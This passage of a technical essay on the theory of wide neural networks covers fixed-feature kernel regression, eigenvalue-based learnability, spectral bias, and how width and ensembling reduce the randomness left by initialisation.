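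share of wrong signs = 1/2 − (1/π) arctan(S/K).

With S = 0.01 and K = 0.001, the squared error is 98% of what always predicting zero would give, yet the predicted sign is wrong only about 3% of the time. A low squared error requires S close to 1, but accurate classification only requires S to be much larger than K.

They then prove that minimum-norm fitting can do well at classification while failing at regression. In one family of examples, there are n^1.5 features, and √n of them have a larger variance than the rest. The target depends on one of these high-variance features, and together they account for a fraction n^(−q) of the total variance. As n grows, the regression and classification errors both go to zero if q is below 1/2. If q is between 1/2 and 3/4, the predictions shrink towards zero but almost all their signs are right. Above 3/4, the signs are no better than guesses. These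 thresholds stay the same when some labels are wrong, as long as fewer than half are. The proof needs Gaussian features, and the paper notes that it does not extend to kernels, whose features can depend on one another in complicated ways. The features of a neural network also depend on one another in this way.

For three reasons, the escape from the 2^C requirement probably doesn't carry over to real networks. One is that the toy model contains only a single rule. In the limit of infinite width it gets every new sign right after just one example, since no other systematic feature is there to point elsewhere. Suppose instead that one feature in 32 computes a second rule, which agrees with the right one on three quarters of all inputs. Solving the same regression with both rules shows that on the remaining quarter, the prediction follows the common rule until

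n > c / [(1 − c²)p],

approximately, where c is the correlation between the two rules, here 0.5. For the 20-bit rule that is roughly 700,000 examples. If the common rule is right on 95% of inputs, c is 0.9 and the number rises to about five million. So the exponential requirement returns, now for the sign as well, and it is harshest for rules that differ from a common approximation in only a few cases.

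Another reason is the random initialisation, which Hebbar deliberately ignored. Under the standard initialisation, the untrained network already outputs numbers of order 1. Training cancels these on the training examples, but in the toy model it leaves them in place on new inputs, where they are much larger than a contribution of 0.001. The output then has the right sign barely more than half the time, unless the output weights start at zero or one averages over many networks.

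Lastly, a real neuron has similar activations at nearby inputs. A weight that helps to fit one label therefore also shifts the predictions around it, so the random features make a systematic contribution on new inputs that tends to be smooth. They behave more like the common rule in the example above than like coin flips.

### Sernau's objection about optimisers

In *Infinite Width Models That Work*, Sernau (2024) disputes that fixed features explain why infinitely wide models have done worse than finite ones, and attributes the gap at least partly to weak optimisers. Theory usually assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most modern networks are trained with Adam, which combines momentum with adaptive step sizes.

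Sernau's first argument is a theorem about what a network with fixed features can express. In an infinitely wide network whose initial weights cover every possible value, every feature that training could have produced is already present. The last layer can replace moving a group of features to new values by raising the weights of the features that already have those values and lowering the weights of the others. Sernau shows that for any small movement of the features, some change in the last layer has the same effect on the output. He adds that gradient descent on the last layer can find any improvement that moving the features would bring, because it stops only where the gradient is zero.

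Hebbar could accept most of this, since his toy model also assumes that the right features are present from the start. He uses it to study how much weight they receive. In Sernau's argument, an improvement means a lower training loss, but every solution in the table above already has a training loss of zero. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which of them gradient descent reaches, or how many examples it needs before it gives most of the weight to the right features.

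Sernau also ran experiments with a six-layer transformer, which he trained for 40,000 steps on C4, a large collection of web text. He replaced the MLP blocks inside it with one of three alternatives, at several widths, and compared the final loss:

- an MLP of the same size with its first weight matrix frozen;
- a finite-width kernel model that follows plain gradient descent;
- the same kernel model with an optimiser he calls ADAM*.

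The plain kernel model did worse than the frozen MLP, although neither could learn features in those blocks. With ADAM*, the kernel model performed much like the frozen MLP across widths. This is good evidence that the optimiser caused part of the gap in his set-up.

The C4 experiment is weaker evidence about Hebbar's claim. Unlike Adam, ADAM* averages the size of the gradients over all features, so every feature shares the same step scale. Sernau made this change so the calculation would remain possible at infinite width, and he proves that the output is still a weighted sum of kernel similarities to the training examples. If the kernel distinguishes the examples, only one such sum fits all the labels. So if training continues until the network interpolates, ADAM* arrives at the same minimum-norm function as plain gradient descent, perhaps much sooner. In 40,000 steps on C4, a model of this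 size cannot come close to fitting every example exactly, so the experiment compares how quickly the models learn, not the functions they would eventually reach.

The kernel he tests also includes only the last layer's contribution, since he reasons that the features do not move in the limit. His baseline therefore omits what the hidden layers add under NTK scaling.

Adam itself leads to a different solution, though not necessarily a better one. Without its averaging over steps, Adam becomes sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) proves that, for a single training input, sign descent from zero finds the fit whose largest weight is as small as possible. In the toy model, we can work out what sign descent does for any number of examples. When N is infinite, the predictions on the training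 set stay proportional to the labels throughout training, so each weight keeps moving in the direction given by the sign of its feature's correlation with the labels. All weights end up the same size, and a feature that matches the labels slightly more often than chance gets as much weight as a perfect one. The perfect features then dominate only if n exceeds about 2/(πp²), or roughly 700 billion examples for the 20-bit rule, so under this calculation an optimiser closer to Adam makes the problem much worse.

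That result depends on the toy model's features. In the linear regressions of *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020), gradient descent reached the minimum-norm solution. Adaptive methods reached different solutions, which predicted better more often than not.

Real networks benefit from pretraining, but fixed-feature networks do not, even with Adam, so a better optimiser cannot explain that benefit either. Sernau expects the frozen models to match the performance of the fully trained transformer as their width goes to infinity, but he left that experiment to future work.

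## Why fixed-feature networks fit smooth functions first

Because real neurons respond similarly to nearby inputs, a sum of random neurons can reproduce some functions with much smaller weights than others. The kernel determines which functions need the smaller weights.

### Eigenfunctions and eigenvalues

Take any function ψ and replace its value at each input x with an average of its values at all inputs x′, weighted by the similarity Θ(x, x′). This usually changes the function's shape. If it only rescales ψ by a factor λ, then ψ is an eigenfunction of the kernel and λ is its eigenvalue:

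average over x′ of Θ(x, x′)ψ(x′) = λψ(x).

The average runs over the distribution of inputs, so the eigenvalues depend on the data as well as on the network.

Smooth functions tend to have the large eigenvalues because averaging over similar inputs preserves slow variation and cancels fast variation. For example, suppose ten inputs are evenly spaced around a circle, with a similarity of 1 between a point and itself, ½ between neighbours and 0 otherwise. A constant function has the eigenvalue (1 + ½ + ½)/10 = 0.2. A wave that rises and falls once around the circle has 0.18, and one that does so three times has 0.07. A function that alternates between +1 and −1 from point to point has an eigenvalue of 0, because each point's two neighbours exactly cancel it.

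Eigenvalues also generalise Hebbar's p, the share of features that compute the right answer. The part of the kernel that comes from the outgoing weights is an average over neurons, and for this part λ equals the average squared correlation between a neuron's activation and ψ. In the toy model, a share p of the features match the rule exactly and the rest are uncorrelated with it, so the rule's eigenvalue is p. But λ also counts neurons that are only partly right, so a rule can have a positive eigenvalue even if no single neuron computes it.

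The kernel Θ(x, x′) is the sum of λᵢψᵢ(x)ψᵢ(x′) over all its eigenfunctions, so regression with this kernel is the same as regression on the features √λᵢψᵢ. Including an amount v of ψᵢ in the prediction requires a weight of v/√λᵢ on that feature, which adds v²/λᵢ to the sum of squared weights. If two eigenfunctions fit the training labels equally well, the minimum-norm solution therefore mostly uses the one with the larger eigenvalue.

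For a fully connected network of any depth, rotating the input doesn't change the distribution of the random weights. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) derives from this that the infinite-width kernel depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. If the inputs are lists of d plus and minus ones, all equally likely, the eigenfunctions are the parities, and for each k, all parities of k coordinates have the same eigenvalue. If the kernel is scaled so that each input has a similarity of 1 to itself, the eigenvalues add up to 1. There are about dᵏ/k! parities of k coordinates when d is much larger than k, so each has an eigenvalue of at most roughly k!/dᵏ.

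The order is not strictly from smooth to sharp. Yang and Salman proved in 2019 that eigenvalues fall with k among even values of k and among odd values, but not always from one k to the next. A network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and no bias terms is an extreme case. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) notes that a ReLU is the sum of a linear function and an even one (a function with the same value at x and −x). The parity of three inputs is neither linear nor even, so its eigenvalue is zero, while the parity of four inputs has a positive eigenvalue despite being sharper. Adding bias terms removes this gap.

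### How n examples limit what the network can learn

In *The Eigenlearning Framework*, Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) measure how much of a target function f the network recovers. They scale f so that its average square is 1, train the network on its labels, and average the product of f and the prediction over new inputs. They call the result, averaged over training sets, the learnability of f. For an eigenfunction, learnability lies between 0 and 1 and equals the average fraction of the function that appears in the prediction.

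They prove that if training uses no penalty, the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions add up to exactly n. This is because minimum-norm fitting projects the target onto the n-dimensional space of functions that the training examples determine, and the diagonal entries of such a projection always sum to n. Changing the kernel therefore can't raise the total, and can only make some functions more learnable by making others less so.

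For the eigenfunctions, they estimate the individual shares as

Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ),

where the threshold κ is the number that makes all the shares add up to n. An eigenfunction with λ = κ has a learnability of one half. The transition is gradual, since learnability rises from 10% to 90% as λ goes from κ/9 to 9κ. Unlike the sum rule, this formula is not a rigorous result. The derivation treats the features as independent Gaussian variables, an assumption that experiments support.

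The toy model is a special case. The rule has the eigenvalue p, and the random features spread the remaining 1 − p over infinitely many functions with vanishingly small eigenvalues. Together those functions have a learnability of (1 − p)/κ, and the rule itself accounts for at most 1 of the n available. So κ is close to (1 − p)/n, and the rule's learnability is

p / (p + κ) ≈ pn / (pn + 1 − p),

which is the share s from the toy model.

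The same reasoning gives a condition for other targets. Let R be the sum of all eigenvalues far below the threshold, and let m be the total learnability of the functions with larger eigenvalues. The small ones then share the remaining n − m, so κ = R/(n − m). The network recovers at least half of a component with eigenvalue λ once

(n − m)λ > R.

A sharp component has a small λ, so fitting it requires a large n. The many functions in R act like a penalty on the weights, even though training includes no such penalty. *Six Lectures* calls this "effective regularization".

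When the target is sharp, training on too few examples can give larger errors than not training at all. The formulas of Simon, Dickens and colleagues imply that the squared error on an eigenfunction at first rises with the number of training examples if its eigenvalue is less than half the ratio of the sum of all squared eigenvalues to the sum of all eigenvalues. The network then fits the labels with smoother functions that happen to match them on the few training inputs but give wrong predictions elsewhere.

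*Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) had already derived equivalent error formulas for noiseless labels by two approximate methods. Its predictions closely matched both kernel regression and trained networks, including on a set of 8,000 handwritten digits. Simon, Dickens and colleagues also found good agreement for networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons, and in one of their tests it held down to a width of 20. So although the theory assumes infinite width, it can describe the average error of some fairly narrow networks.

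Random errors in the labels multiply the test error. If the errors have variance ε² and also affect the test labels, the expected squared error is

E₀ · [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + ε²], with E₀ = n / (n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²),

where vᵢ is the amount of ψᵢ in the target. In the toy model almost every Lᵢ is tiny, so E₀ is close to 1 and fitting the noise does little harm. If the i-th largest eigenvalue falls like 1/i², solving the equations gives E₀ = 2. Even after the network has learned the target, its error is then twice the noise variance, half from the test labels themselves and half from having fitted the noise. *Six Lectures* shows that this extra error vanishes for large n if eigenvalues fall only slightly faster than 1/i, for instance like 1/(i log²i).

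### The number of examples for a high-degree target

On a sphere in d dimensions, the eigenfunctions are polynomials of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, and about dᵏ/k! of them have degree k. Bordelon and colleagues find that when the number of training examples n is a large multiple of d^ℓ, the network has learned the components of degree below ℓ, is learning those of degree ℓ, and has learned almost nothing of higher degree. They saw these stages in regression with a Gaussian kernel in 20 dimensions. The error dropped steeply at about 20 examples and again at about 210, which are roughly the numbers of eigenfunctions of degree 1 and 2. Adding a penalty on the weights made the drops more gradual.

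Ghorbani and colleagues prove a version of this for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, with or without noise in the labels. If the number of training examples n is well below d^(ℓ+1), where d is the input dimension, no method based on a rotation-invariant kernel can beat the best polynomial of degree ℓ. Kernel regression matches that polynomial once n is well above d^ℓ, and it does best as the regularization penalty goes to zero. Extra layers do not help, because the kernel of a deeper fully connected network is still rotation-invariant.

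They also show that with unlimited data but a limited width N between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), training only the outgoing weights fits polynomials of degree ℓ at best, and training the linearised incoming weights fits degree ℓ + 1 at best. In simulations with 20 to 100 dimensions, the first method could not beat a constant prediction on a simple quadratic target, and the second could not beat one on a cubic target. Fitting the outgoing weights worked much better on the cubic target when they used their knowledge of it to align each hidden neuron with a single coordinate. A network of moderate size can therefore express the target, but too many random features point in directions that don't help fit it.

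For a sparse parity, the sum rule gives an exact lower bound on the number of examples needed. With 35 inputs of plus or minus one, there are 52,360 parities of four inputs. A fully connected kernel treats them all alike, and their learnabilities add up to at most n, the number of examples, so each is at most n/52,360. Recovering half of the target therefore takes at least 26,180 examples, whatever the depth or activation function. With 1,000 examples, the learnability is at most 1.9%, and the expected squared error is at least 96% of the error from always predicting zero.

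The true requirement is higher because other functions also use up learnability. Suppose the network first learns all 7,176 parities of three or fewer inputs, and that the parities of more than four inputs have the same total eigenvalue as those of exactly four. The threshold formula then gives about 86,000 examples to recover half of the target. Specifying the four inputs takes only about 16 bits, so a learner that rules out every four-input parity inconsistent with the data would need around 16 examples. Networks whose features change during training can learn such parities from far fewer examples than the kernel needs.

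With 1,000 examples of a four-input parity, the network predicts the right sign on at most about 54% of new inputs, whereas in the toy model the sign could be right even when the prediction was far too small. With that many examples, the network has largely learned the constant function and the 35 single inputs, so it also fits chance correlations between the parity labels and these 36 functions. By the formulas of Simon, Dickens and colleagues, these correlations add an error of about 0.19 to a typical prediction, ten times the 0.019 that the parity contributes.

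Symmetry gives no useful bound for the parity of all d inputs because there is only one such function. Simon, Dickens and colleagues use Yang and Salman's ordering instead. If d is odd, none of the 2^(d−1) parities of an odd number of inputs is less learnable than the full parity, so the full parity's learnability is at most n/2^(d−1). For 35 inputs, recovering half of the full parity takes at least 8.6 billion examples.

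### Uneven inputs lower the requirement

These counts assume that inputs vary equally in every direction. In real pictures, a few directions hold much of the variation. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, give a formula for this case. They rotate the inputs so that the coordinates are uncorrelated, and write γᵢ for the variance of coordinate i. A polynomial with degree aᵢ in coordinate i, and total degree k, then has the eigenvalue

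λ ≈ cₖ · γ₁^a₁ · γ₂^a₂ · … ,

where cₖ depends on the kernel and on the typical length of an input. The eigenfunctions are approximately Hermite polynomials, the standard set of orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian data.

Suppose 35 coordinates have a total variance of 1. If they all vary equally, the product of four of them has the eigenvalue c₄/35⁴, or about c₄/1,500,000. If instead those four each have a variance of 0.2 and the other 31 share the remaining 0.2, the eigenvalue is c₄ · 0.2⁴ = c₄/625, which is 2,401 times larger. The number of examples needed falls by roughly the same factor if the threshold formula's other terms stay similar. A product of four low-variance coordinates becomes harder to learn. Whether a fixed-feature network can learn a rule therefore depends on whether the rule uses the directions in which the data vary most.

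Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases and tested it on three image datasets, CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet. They predicted the test error at each n by measuring only the covariance of the inputs and how the target breaks down into polynomials, without computing a kernel matrix. The predictions were accurate for both artificial polynomial targets and targets based on the real labels.

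The formula requires cₖ to fall fast enough with k and the data to be roughly Gaussian. It worked better on complex photographs than on simpler data, such as handwritten digits and tables of measurements. For ReLU networks, the variance also has to be spread over many directions. In the example above, the variance is concentrated in about six, so the factor of 2,401 is only a rough guide.

### The order of learning during training

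In 2019, Rahaman and colleagues were among several groups to show spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit the slowly varying parts of a target early in training and the rapidly varying parts later. With a fixed kernel and plenty of data, this follows from the training equation, because the error in the component ψᵢ shrinks like e^(−λᵢt). By time t, the network has fitted the components with eigenvalues well above 1/t. A component with an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller takes a hundred times as long to fit.

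Lavie and colleagues illustrate this with a regression on Legendre polynomials, a family of orthogonal polynomials on an interval. Under the usual definition, higher-degree polynomials have a smaller average square, so gradient descent uses mostly low degrees and adds small amounts of the higher ones to fit what is left over. Rescaling the polynomials strengthens or weakens this preference without changing which functions the model can express. The preference therefore comes from the relative size of the features, and a different architecture can change it.

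Simon, Dickens and colleagues connect the order in which a network learns functions during training with the order in which it learns them as the training set grows. Stopping at time t has nearly the same effect as adding a penalty on the weights, with a threshold of about 1/t. Early in training, this threshold is higher than the one set by the number of examples, n, so more examples hardly improve the result. Later, the threshold set by n is higher, and further training no longer helps. The theory reproduces what Nakkiran and colleagues saw in image classifiers in 2020, when error curves for different training-set sizes overlapped at first and then separated. A network that interpolates its training set is in the later phase, so n rather than training time determines how sharp a function it learns.

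Networks whose features change during training still learn targets in part of the same order. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks in the feature-learning regime on polynomial targets, using new examples at every step, and recorded how long each target took to reach a small error. The kernel's eigenvalues predicted the order well, but the time grew only as 1/√λ, where λ is the target's eigenvalue. A target with a hundredfold smaller eigenvalue therefore took ten times as long to learn, compared with a hundred times as long when features are fixed.

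### The fitted curve in one dimension

With a single number as input, one can derive the shape of the fitted function. Suppose that neuron i computes ReLU(x − tᵢ), which has a bend at tᵢ, and that there are ρ evenly spaced bends per unit of length. Training chooses the outgoing weights wᵢ. At each tᵢ the slope of the curve changes by wᵢ, so its second derivative is f″ = ρw, and therefore

Σ wᵢ² = (1/ρ) ∫ f″(x)² dx.

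The minimum-norm solution is the curve through the training points with the smallest total squared second derivative. This curve is a cubic spline, a chain of cubic polynomials that join without a visible corner. Williams and colleagues in 2019, and Jin and Montúfar in 2020, proved this kind of result for fixed-feature networks whose bends start out evenly spread. If the bends are denser in one place, curvature there adds less to the norm.

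Minimising the sum of absolute weights instead minimises ∫|f″|, which straight segments between the points achieve. Training both layers with an L2 penalty has the same effect because the weights can be rescaled without changing the function, for example by doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight. At the scaling that minimises the penalty, the two squared weights add up to twice the size of the neuron's change in slope, so the total penalty is proportional to the sum of absolute slope changes.

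For the points (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the cubic spline has a rounded top and passes through 0.69 at x = 0.5, while the straight segments form a tent and pass through 0.5. The total absolute change in slope is 3 for the spline and 2 for the tent. The integral of the squared second derivative is 6 for the spline but infinite for the tent, because the tent's whole change in slope happens at one point. Moving features put a corner in the curve, but both curves are continuous, so neither has the sudden jump in output that makes a function sharp.

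Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli (2021), in *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks*, prove a related result for networks with one hidden layer and mean-field scaling. They add random noise to each training step and an L2 penalty on all weights, including the added constants. As the noise shrinks to zero, the fitted curve becomes piecewise linear with at most three bends between neighbouring training inputs. The number of bends thus depends on n and not on N. The penalty may be constant or may also shrink to zero. The results differ in what they assume about penalties and noise:

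| Source | Features | Penalty | Added noise | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues; Jin and Montúfar | fixed, bends evenly spread | none | none | cubic spline |
| Williams and colleagues | moving | none | none | bends gather near some training inputs |
| Savarese and colleagues (2019) | free to take any value | smallest sum of squared weights that fits | none | straight segments are optimal |
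| Blanc and colleagues (2020) | moving | none | in the labels | straight segments with the fewest possible bends |
| Shevchenko and colleagues | moving | L2, constant or shrinking | in the training steps, shrinking | straight segments, at most three bends between inputs |

Shevchenko and colleagues also trained networks of 1,000 neurons without noise or a penalty. These networks also produced piecewise linear curves, although one curve had two bends where one would have been enough. The experiments give some support for straight segments in unregularised training with moving features, but the limit of three bends does not apply there.

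### Testing whether training picks the smoothest fit

In *Does SGD Implicitly Optimize for Smoothness?*, Volhejn and Lampert tested the idea on images. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 ReLUs to tell apart two handwritten digits, covering all 45 pairs, until they fitted the training set almost exactly. Two of their four measures of smoothness depend on how steep the function is: its average slope at test images, and how much its output varies along a line between two images. The other two depend on how much the slope changes, either along such a line or summed over all neurons.

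The first test used training sets of increasing size. The smoothest function that fits a larger set cannot be smoother than the smoothest one that fits a subset of it, so if training finds the smoothest fit, roughness should never fall as examples are added. Both measures of changing slope rose at every step for every pair of digits (a rank correlation of 1.0). The two measures of steepness went up and down, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.07. This is a fairly weak test, since a measure could also rise because fitting more examples takes larger weights.

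In a second, more direct test, they penalised each measure in turn to look for a smoother function that still fitted the training set. For steepness, they found functions that scored about 70% lower, measured from the lowest possible value, so ordinary training clearly does not minimise steepness. For changes in slope, the improvement was only about 10%, although a better search might have found a larger one.

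These results suggest that training avoids unnecessary bending rather than steepness, the usual measure of smoothness. This is consistent with the one-dimensional theory, in which the spline minimises squared curvature and the straight segments minimise absolute curvature. However, Volhejn and Lampert used narrow networks with very small starting weights, which makes features more likely to move, so their result does not test the fixed-feature regime. Pairs of digits are also fairly easy to separate with a smooth function, so the experiment does not show what training would do with labels that only a sharp rule explains.

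## How width averages out the randomness of initialisation

Two narrow networks with the same architecture and training data can learn very different functions if they start from different random weights. In Hebbar's experiments with four points in the plane, small networks learned many different functions across runs, each fairly simple and jagged. As he widened the networks, the functions seemed to converge to a single, very smooth one. Hebbar thought this function would take a much larger circuit to compute than the jagged ones, and called it a limiting ensemble of features. He describes the experiment in a few sentences, without a full protocol or a numerical measure of smoothness, so it is better treated as an illustration than as a test.

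### The average function and the fluctuation around it

Suppose we train many networks of width N on the same data, each from its own random start. The prediction of any one of them is

f_N(x) = f̄_N(x) + δ_N(x),

where f̄_N is the average over all starts and δ_N is this network's deviation from it. The deviations average to zero, so the expected squared error of a single network is the squared error of f̄_N plus the variance of δ_N. Averaging the outputs of M independently started networks, known as ensembling, divides that variance by M and leaves f̄_N unchanged.

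Widening the network also reduces the variance of the trained function across initialisations. With fixed features, the kernel is an average over N random neurons, so it differs from its infinite-width limit by about 1/√N. This causes an error of the same order in the trained function, so the function's variance falls like 1/N. Quadrupling the width therefore halves the typical fluctuation.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, give an exact formula for N independent Gaussian features whose weights start at zero:

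variance at x = r(x)² · ‖f∞‖² / (N − n − 1).

Here r(x)² measures how much the n training inputs leave undetermined at x, and ‖f∞‖² is the sum of squared weights that the infinite-width model needs to fit the labels. Because of the denominator, N has to be large compared with n for the variance to be small. With 1,000 examples, going from 1,100 features to 2,000 cuts the variance about tenfold. The numerator is larger for sharp targets, because functions with small eigenvalues need large weights. At a given width, networks that fit a sharp target therefore disagree more than networks that fit a smooth one.

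Widening doesn't remove what training leaves of the untrained network's own output. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, isolate this remainder by rearranging the kernel regression formula for an infinitely wide network:

f∞(x) = k(x)ᵀG⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀG⁻¹y₀].

Only the term in brackets varies from one initialisation to another. Suppose that only the last layer trains, that starting outputs have a standard deviation of 1, and that a new input has a similarity of 0.8 to the only training example. The first term is then 0.8 times the label, and the second has a standard deviation of 0.6. About 9% of infinitely wide networks would give the new input the opposite sign to the label. The spread is at least as large if all layers train, as He and colleagues prove.

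The runs can therefore all converge to the same function, as Hebbar's seemed to, only if something suppresses the starting output. Small output weights, mean-field scaling or subtracting f₀ from the prediction would suppress it.

### When one wide network matches an ensemble

A wide model with fixed features can be split into M narrower ones, and its kernel is the average of their M kernels. Training the wide model solves one regression with this average kernel, whereas training an ensemble solves M regressions, one per kernel, and averages their predictions. The two results can differ because solving a regression involves inverting the kernel matrix, which is a nonlinear operation.

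A small original calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose there is one training example, with label 1, and random features of two equally common types. Type A has the value 1 at the training input and 2 at a new input, and type B has the values 2 and 1. The minimum-norm prediction at the new input is the sum of the products of each feature's two values, divided by the sum of its squared values at the training input. With infinitely many features, this is 2/2.5 = 0.8. A model with only two features predicts 2 if both are type A, 0.5 if both are type B, and 0.8 if it has one of each, so an infinite ensemble of such models predicts 1.025. With 100 features per model, the ensemble predicts about 0.803, and single models scatter around that with a standard deviation of about 0.05. With N features per model, the scatter falls like 1/√N, but the difference between the ensemble's prediction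 and the infinite-width prediction falls like 1/N. An ensemble of moderately wide models therefore comes much closer to the infinite-width prediction than a typical single model.

Dern and colleagues go further, stating as a theorem that an infinite ensemble exactly equals the infinite-width model under mild conditions on the features, as long as each member has more features than there are training examples. This is true for independent Gaussian features. But features of types A and B also meet the listed conditions, and with them the ensemble stays slightly above 0.8 at every finite width, so in general the equality can only be approximate. The approximation can be very good. When Dern and colleagues averaged 10,000 models with ReLU features, each fitted to the same six points, they could see no difference between the average and the infinite-width curve.

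The ensemble does not match the infinite-width model if its members have fewer features than there are training examples. Such members cannot interpolate, and their average behaves like kernel regression with a penalty on the weights. In a test with 12 examples from a dataset of house prices, the gap between the ensemble and the infinite-width model was large below 12 features and small above. An explicit penalty also creates a gap, but one at most proportional to the penalty's strength.

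An ensemble and a single model with the same total number of features should have about the same variance, since M models of width N and one model of width MN both have about 1/M the variance of one model of width N. Dern and colleagues report a similar result for trained networks, with ensembles of three-layer MLPs of width 256 having roughly the same test error as single networks with equally many parameters. But the number of parameters in a deep network grows like N², so sixteen networks of width 256 have about as many as one of width 1,024. Averaging the sixteen divides the variance by 16, while using the wider network divides it only by about 4. Equal test errors then suggest that variance was a small part of the error, or that the wider network had a better average function.

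### What happens with trained networks

In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) trained fully connected networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 pictures reduced to ten numbers each. The error of single networks peaked near the smallest width that could fit the training set, then fell slowly towards an extrapolated 5.4% as width increased. When they averaged the outputs of 20 networks, the error was nearly the same at every width beyond the peak. So on this task, almost all the improvement from widening came from removing random variation.

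They also explain why the extra error of a single network should fall like 1/N. Fluctuations shift the boundary between the two classes, but the effects of shifts in opposite directions cancel to first order, so the extra error is proportional to the variance of the fluctuations. They measured a decline of about N^(−0.84), without fixing the exponent in advance.

On CIFAR-10, lower variance could not fully explain the effect of width. Single convolutional networks just wide enough to fit the training images classified 67–72% of new images correctly, but ensembles of 20 reached 80.5–80.7%. The widest single networks reached just under 77.5%, and ensembles of wider networks did no better than the narrow ensembles. So the average function must have changed with width. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the kernels of the narrower networks changed usefully during training.

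A second study by an overlapping group supports this reading. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, trained networks with three hidden layers to sort pictures of clothes into two groups. They subtracted each network's initial output from its current output and multiplied the difference by an adjustable constant α. When they lowered α in proportion to 1/√N as the width N grew, so that widening did not push the networks towards fixed features, the ensemble's error hardly depended on width.

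Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, found that single wide networks did better than ensembles of narrower ones, the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result. They used maximal update scaling, so features kept changing during training even at large widths, and they mostly showed the networks each training example only once. The gap was larger on photographs and text than on simple images. They call this gap the "bias of narrower width", the part of the error that averaging over random initialisations cannot remove.

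This bias also appeared in a small network with nearly fixed features, trained on a quadratic function of five inputs. The eigenvalues of the average kernel were almost the same at all widths, but in narrow networks more of the target fell on eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, which take longer to learn. This result needn't conflict with the near-equality in the previous section, which applies to models that interpolate. Training on fresh examples stops well before the network has learned every component, and stopping early acts like a penalty on the weights.

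Vyas and colleagues also trained repeatedly on 50,000 pictures, half of them with noisy labels. In that test, some ensembles of narrower networks beat ensembles of wider ones. Whether averaging or widening works better therefore depends on the data, the scaling and how long training lasts.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also finds a difference, using larger models. It trains language models that differ only in their starting weights and data order, and averages their logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next word. According to the scaling laws it fits, the loss levels off at a lower value as the ensemble grows than as a single model gains parameters. These laws extrapolate from finite models, and a model can gain parameters in ways other than width.

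Ensembles may have a further advantage on data unlike the training set. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) summarises two earlier results. Zhang and Bottou (2023) found that a large network performs about as well as an ensemble of narrower ones with the same total number of parameters when the test data resemble the training data. Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the large network does worse than the ensemble on unfamiliar data, even with equal computation. Narrow networks that agree with a wide one on ordinary test examples may therefore still rely on different features.

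### Agreement across widths does not show that features stayed fixed

Under NTK scaling, widening a network reduces its random variation and also makes its features move less, but these are separate effects. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes width as a combination of duplication and averaging. Under NTK scaling, replacing each neuron with four copies leaves the kernel unchanged, so no randomness averages out, but each neuron moves only half as far to produce the same change in the output. Under mean-field scaling, the same copying changes neither the function nor the neurons' movement, while adding new random neurons reduces random variation and leaves the features free to move.

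Training can give nearly the same result on every run even when the features change. With mean-field scaling, how a neuron changes during training depends on its own starting weights and on the output of the whole population. That output is an average over all N neurons, so when N is large, the random initialisation hardly affects it. Individual neurons still differ from run to run, but their overall distribution changes in nearly the same way each time.

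Geiger and colleagues tested this directly in the clothing experiments by training 20 networks from different starts at each setting and varying α over eleven orders of magnitude. The variance of the output fell like 1/N both with fixed features and with feature learning, except at very small α, where it blew up. Yet in the feature-learning regime, training changed the kernel by more than its original size.

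Vyas and colleagues found agreement in much larger networks, again with features that move. They compared predictions on individual test examples as well as average losses. The width needed for near-agreement depended on the task:

| Training data | Amount of training | Width for near-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, small pictures | one pass through five million pictures | about 128 |
| ImageNet, photographs | four passes with altered copies | about 512 |
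| Wikitext-103, text | one pass | about 4,000 |

On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, narrower networks matched the wider ones early in training but then fell behind, so longer training would require wider networks. After training on CIFAR-5m, the inputs to the neurons in the last block no longer followed their initial bell curve, but their distribution was almost the same across widths. The features had therefore changed in much the same way in all the networks.

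Agreement at ordinary widths may be a sign of feature learning. Vyas and colleagues compared maximal update scaling with NTK scaling in a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with the two set to behave identically at width 128. As width increased, the networks with maximal update scaling soon stopped changing. Those with NTK scaling kept changing because their features moved less and less, and they trained more slowly and made more errors.

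Hebbar's runs could therefore have agreed whether or not their features moved. The smoothness of the limiting function is better evidence that the features stayed fixed, because in one dimension fixed features give a rounded curve, while moving features can give straight segments with corners. But Hebbar judged smoothness by eye and could easily have missed a few slight corners.

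## Why a single randomly drawn network can be simple when the average is not

A rival account of why networks generalise attributes it mostly to the architecture. On this account, far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complex ones, so almost any procedure that finds a setting that fits the data will probably find a simple function, and gradient descent adds little except speed. This seems to contradict Hebbar's claim that a very wide network ends up as an unwieldy mixture of weak features.

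### The prior over functions

Suppose we draw all the weights of a network at random. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that the network computes the function f.

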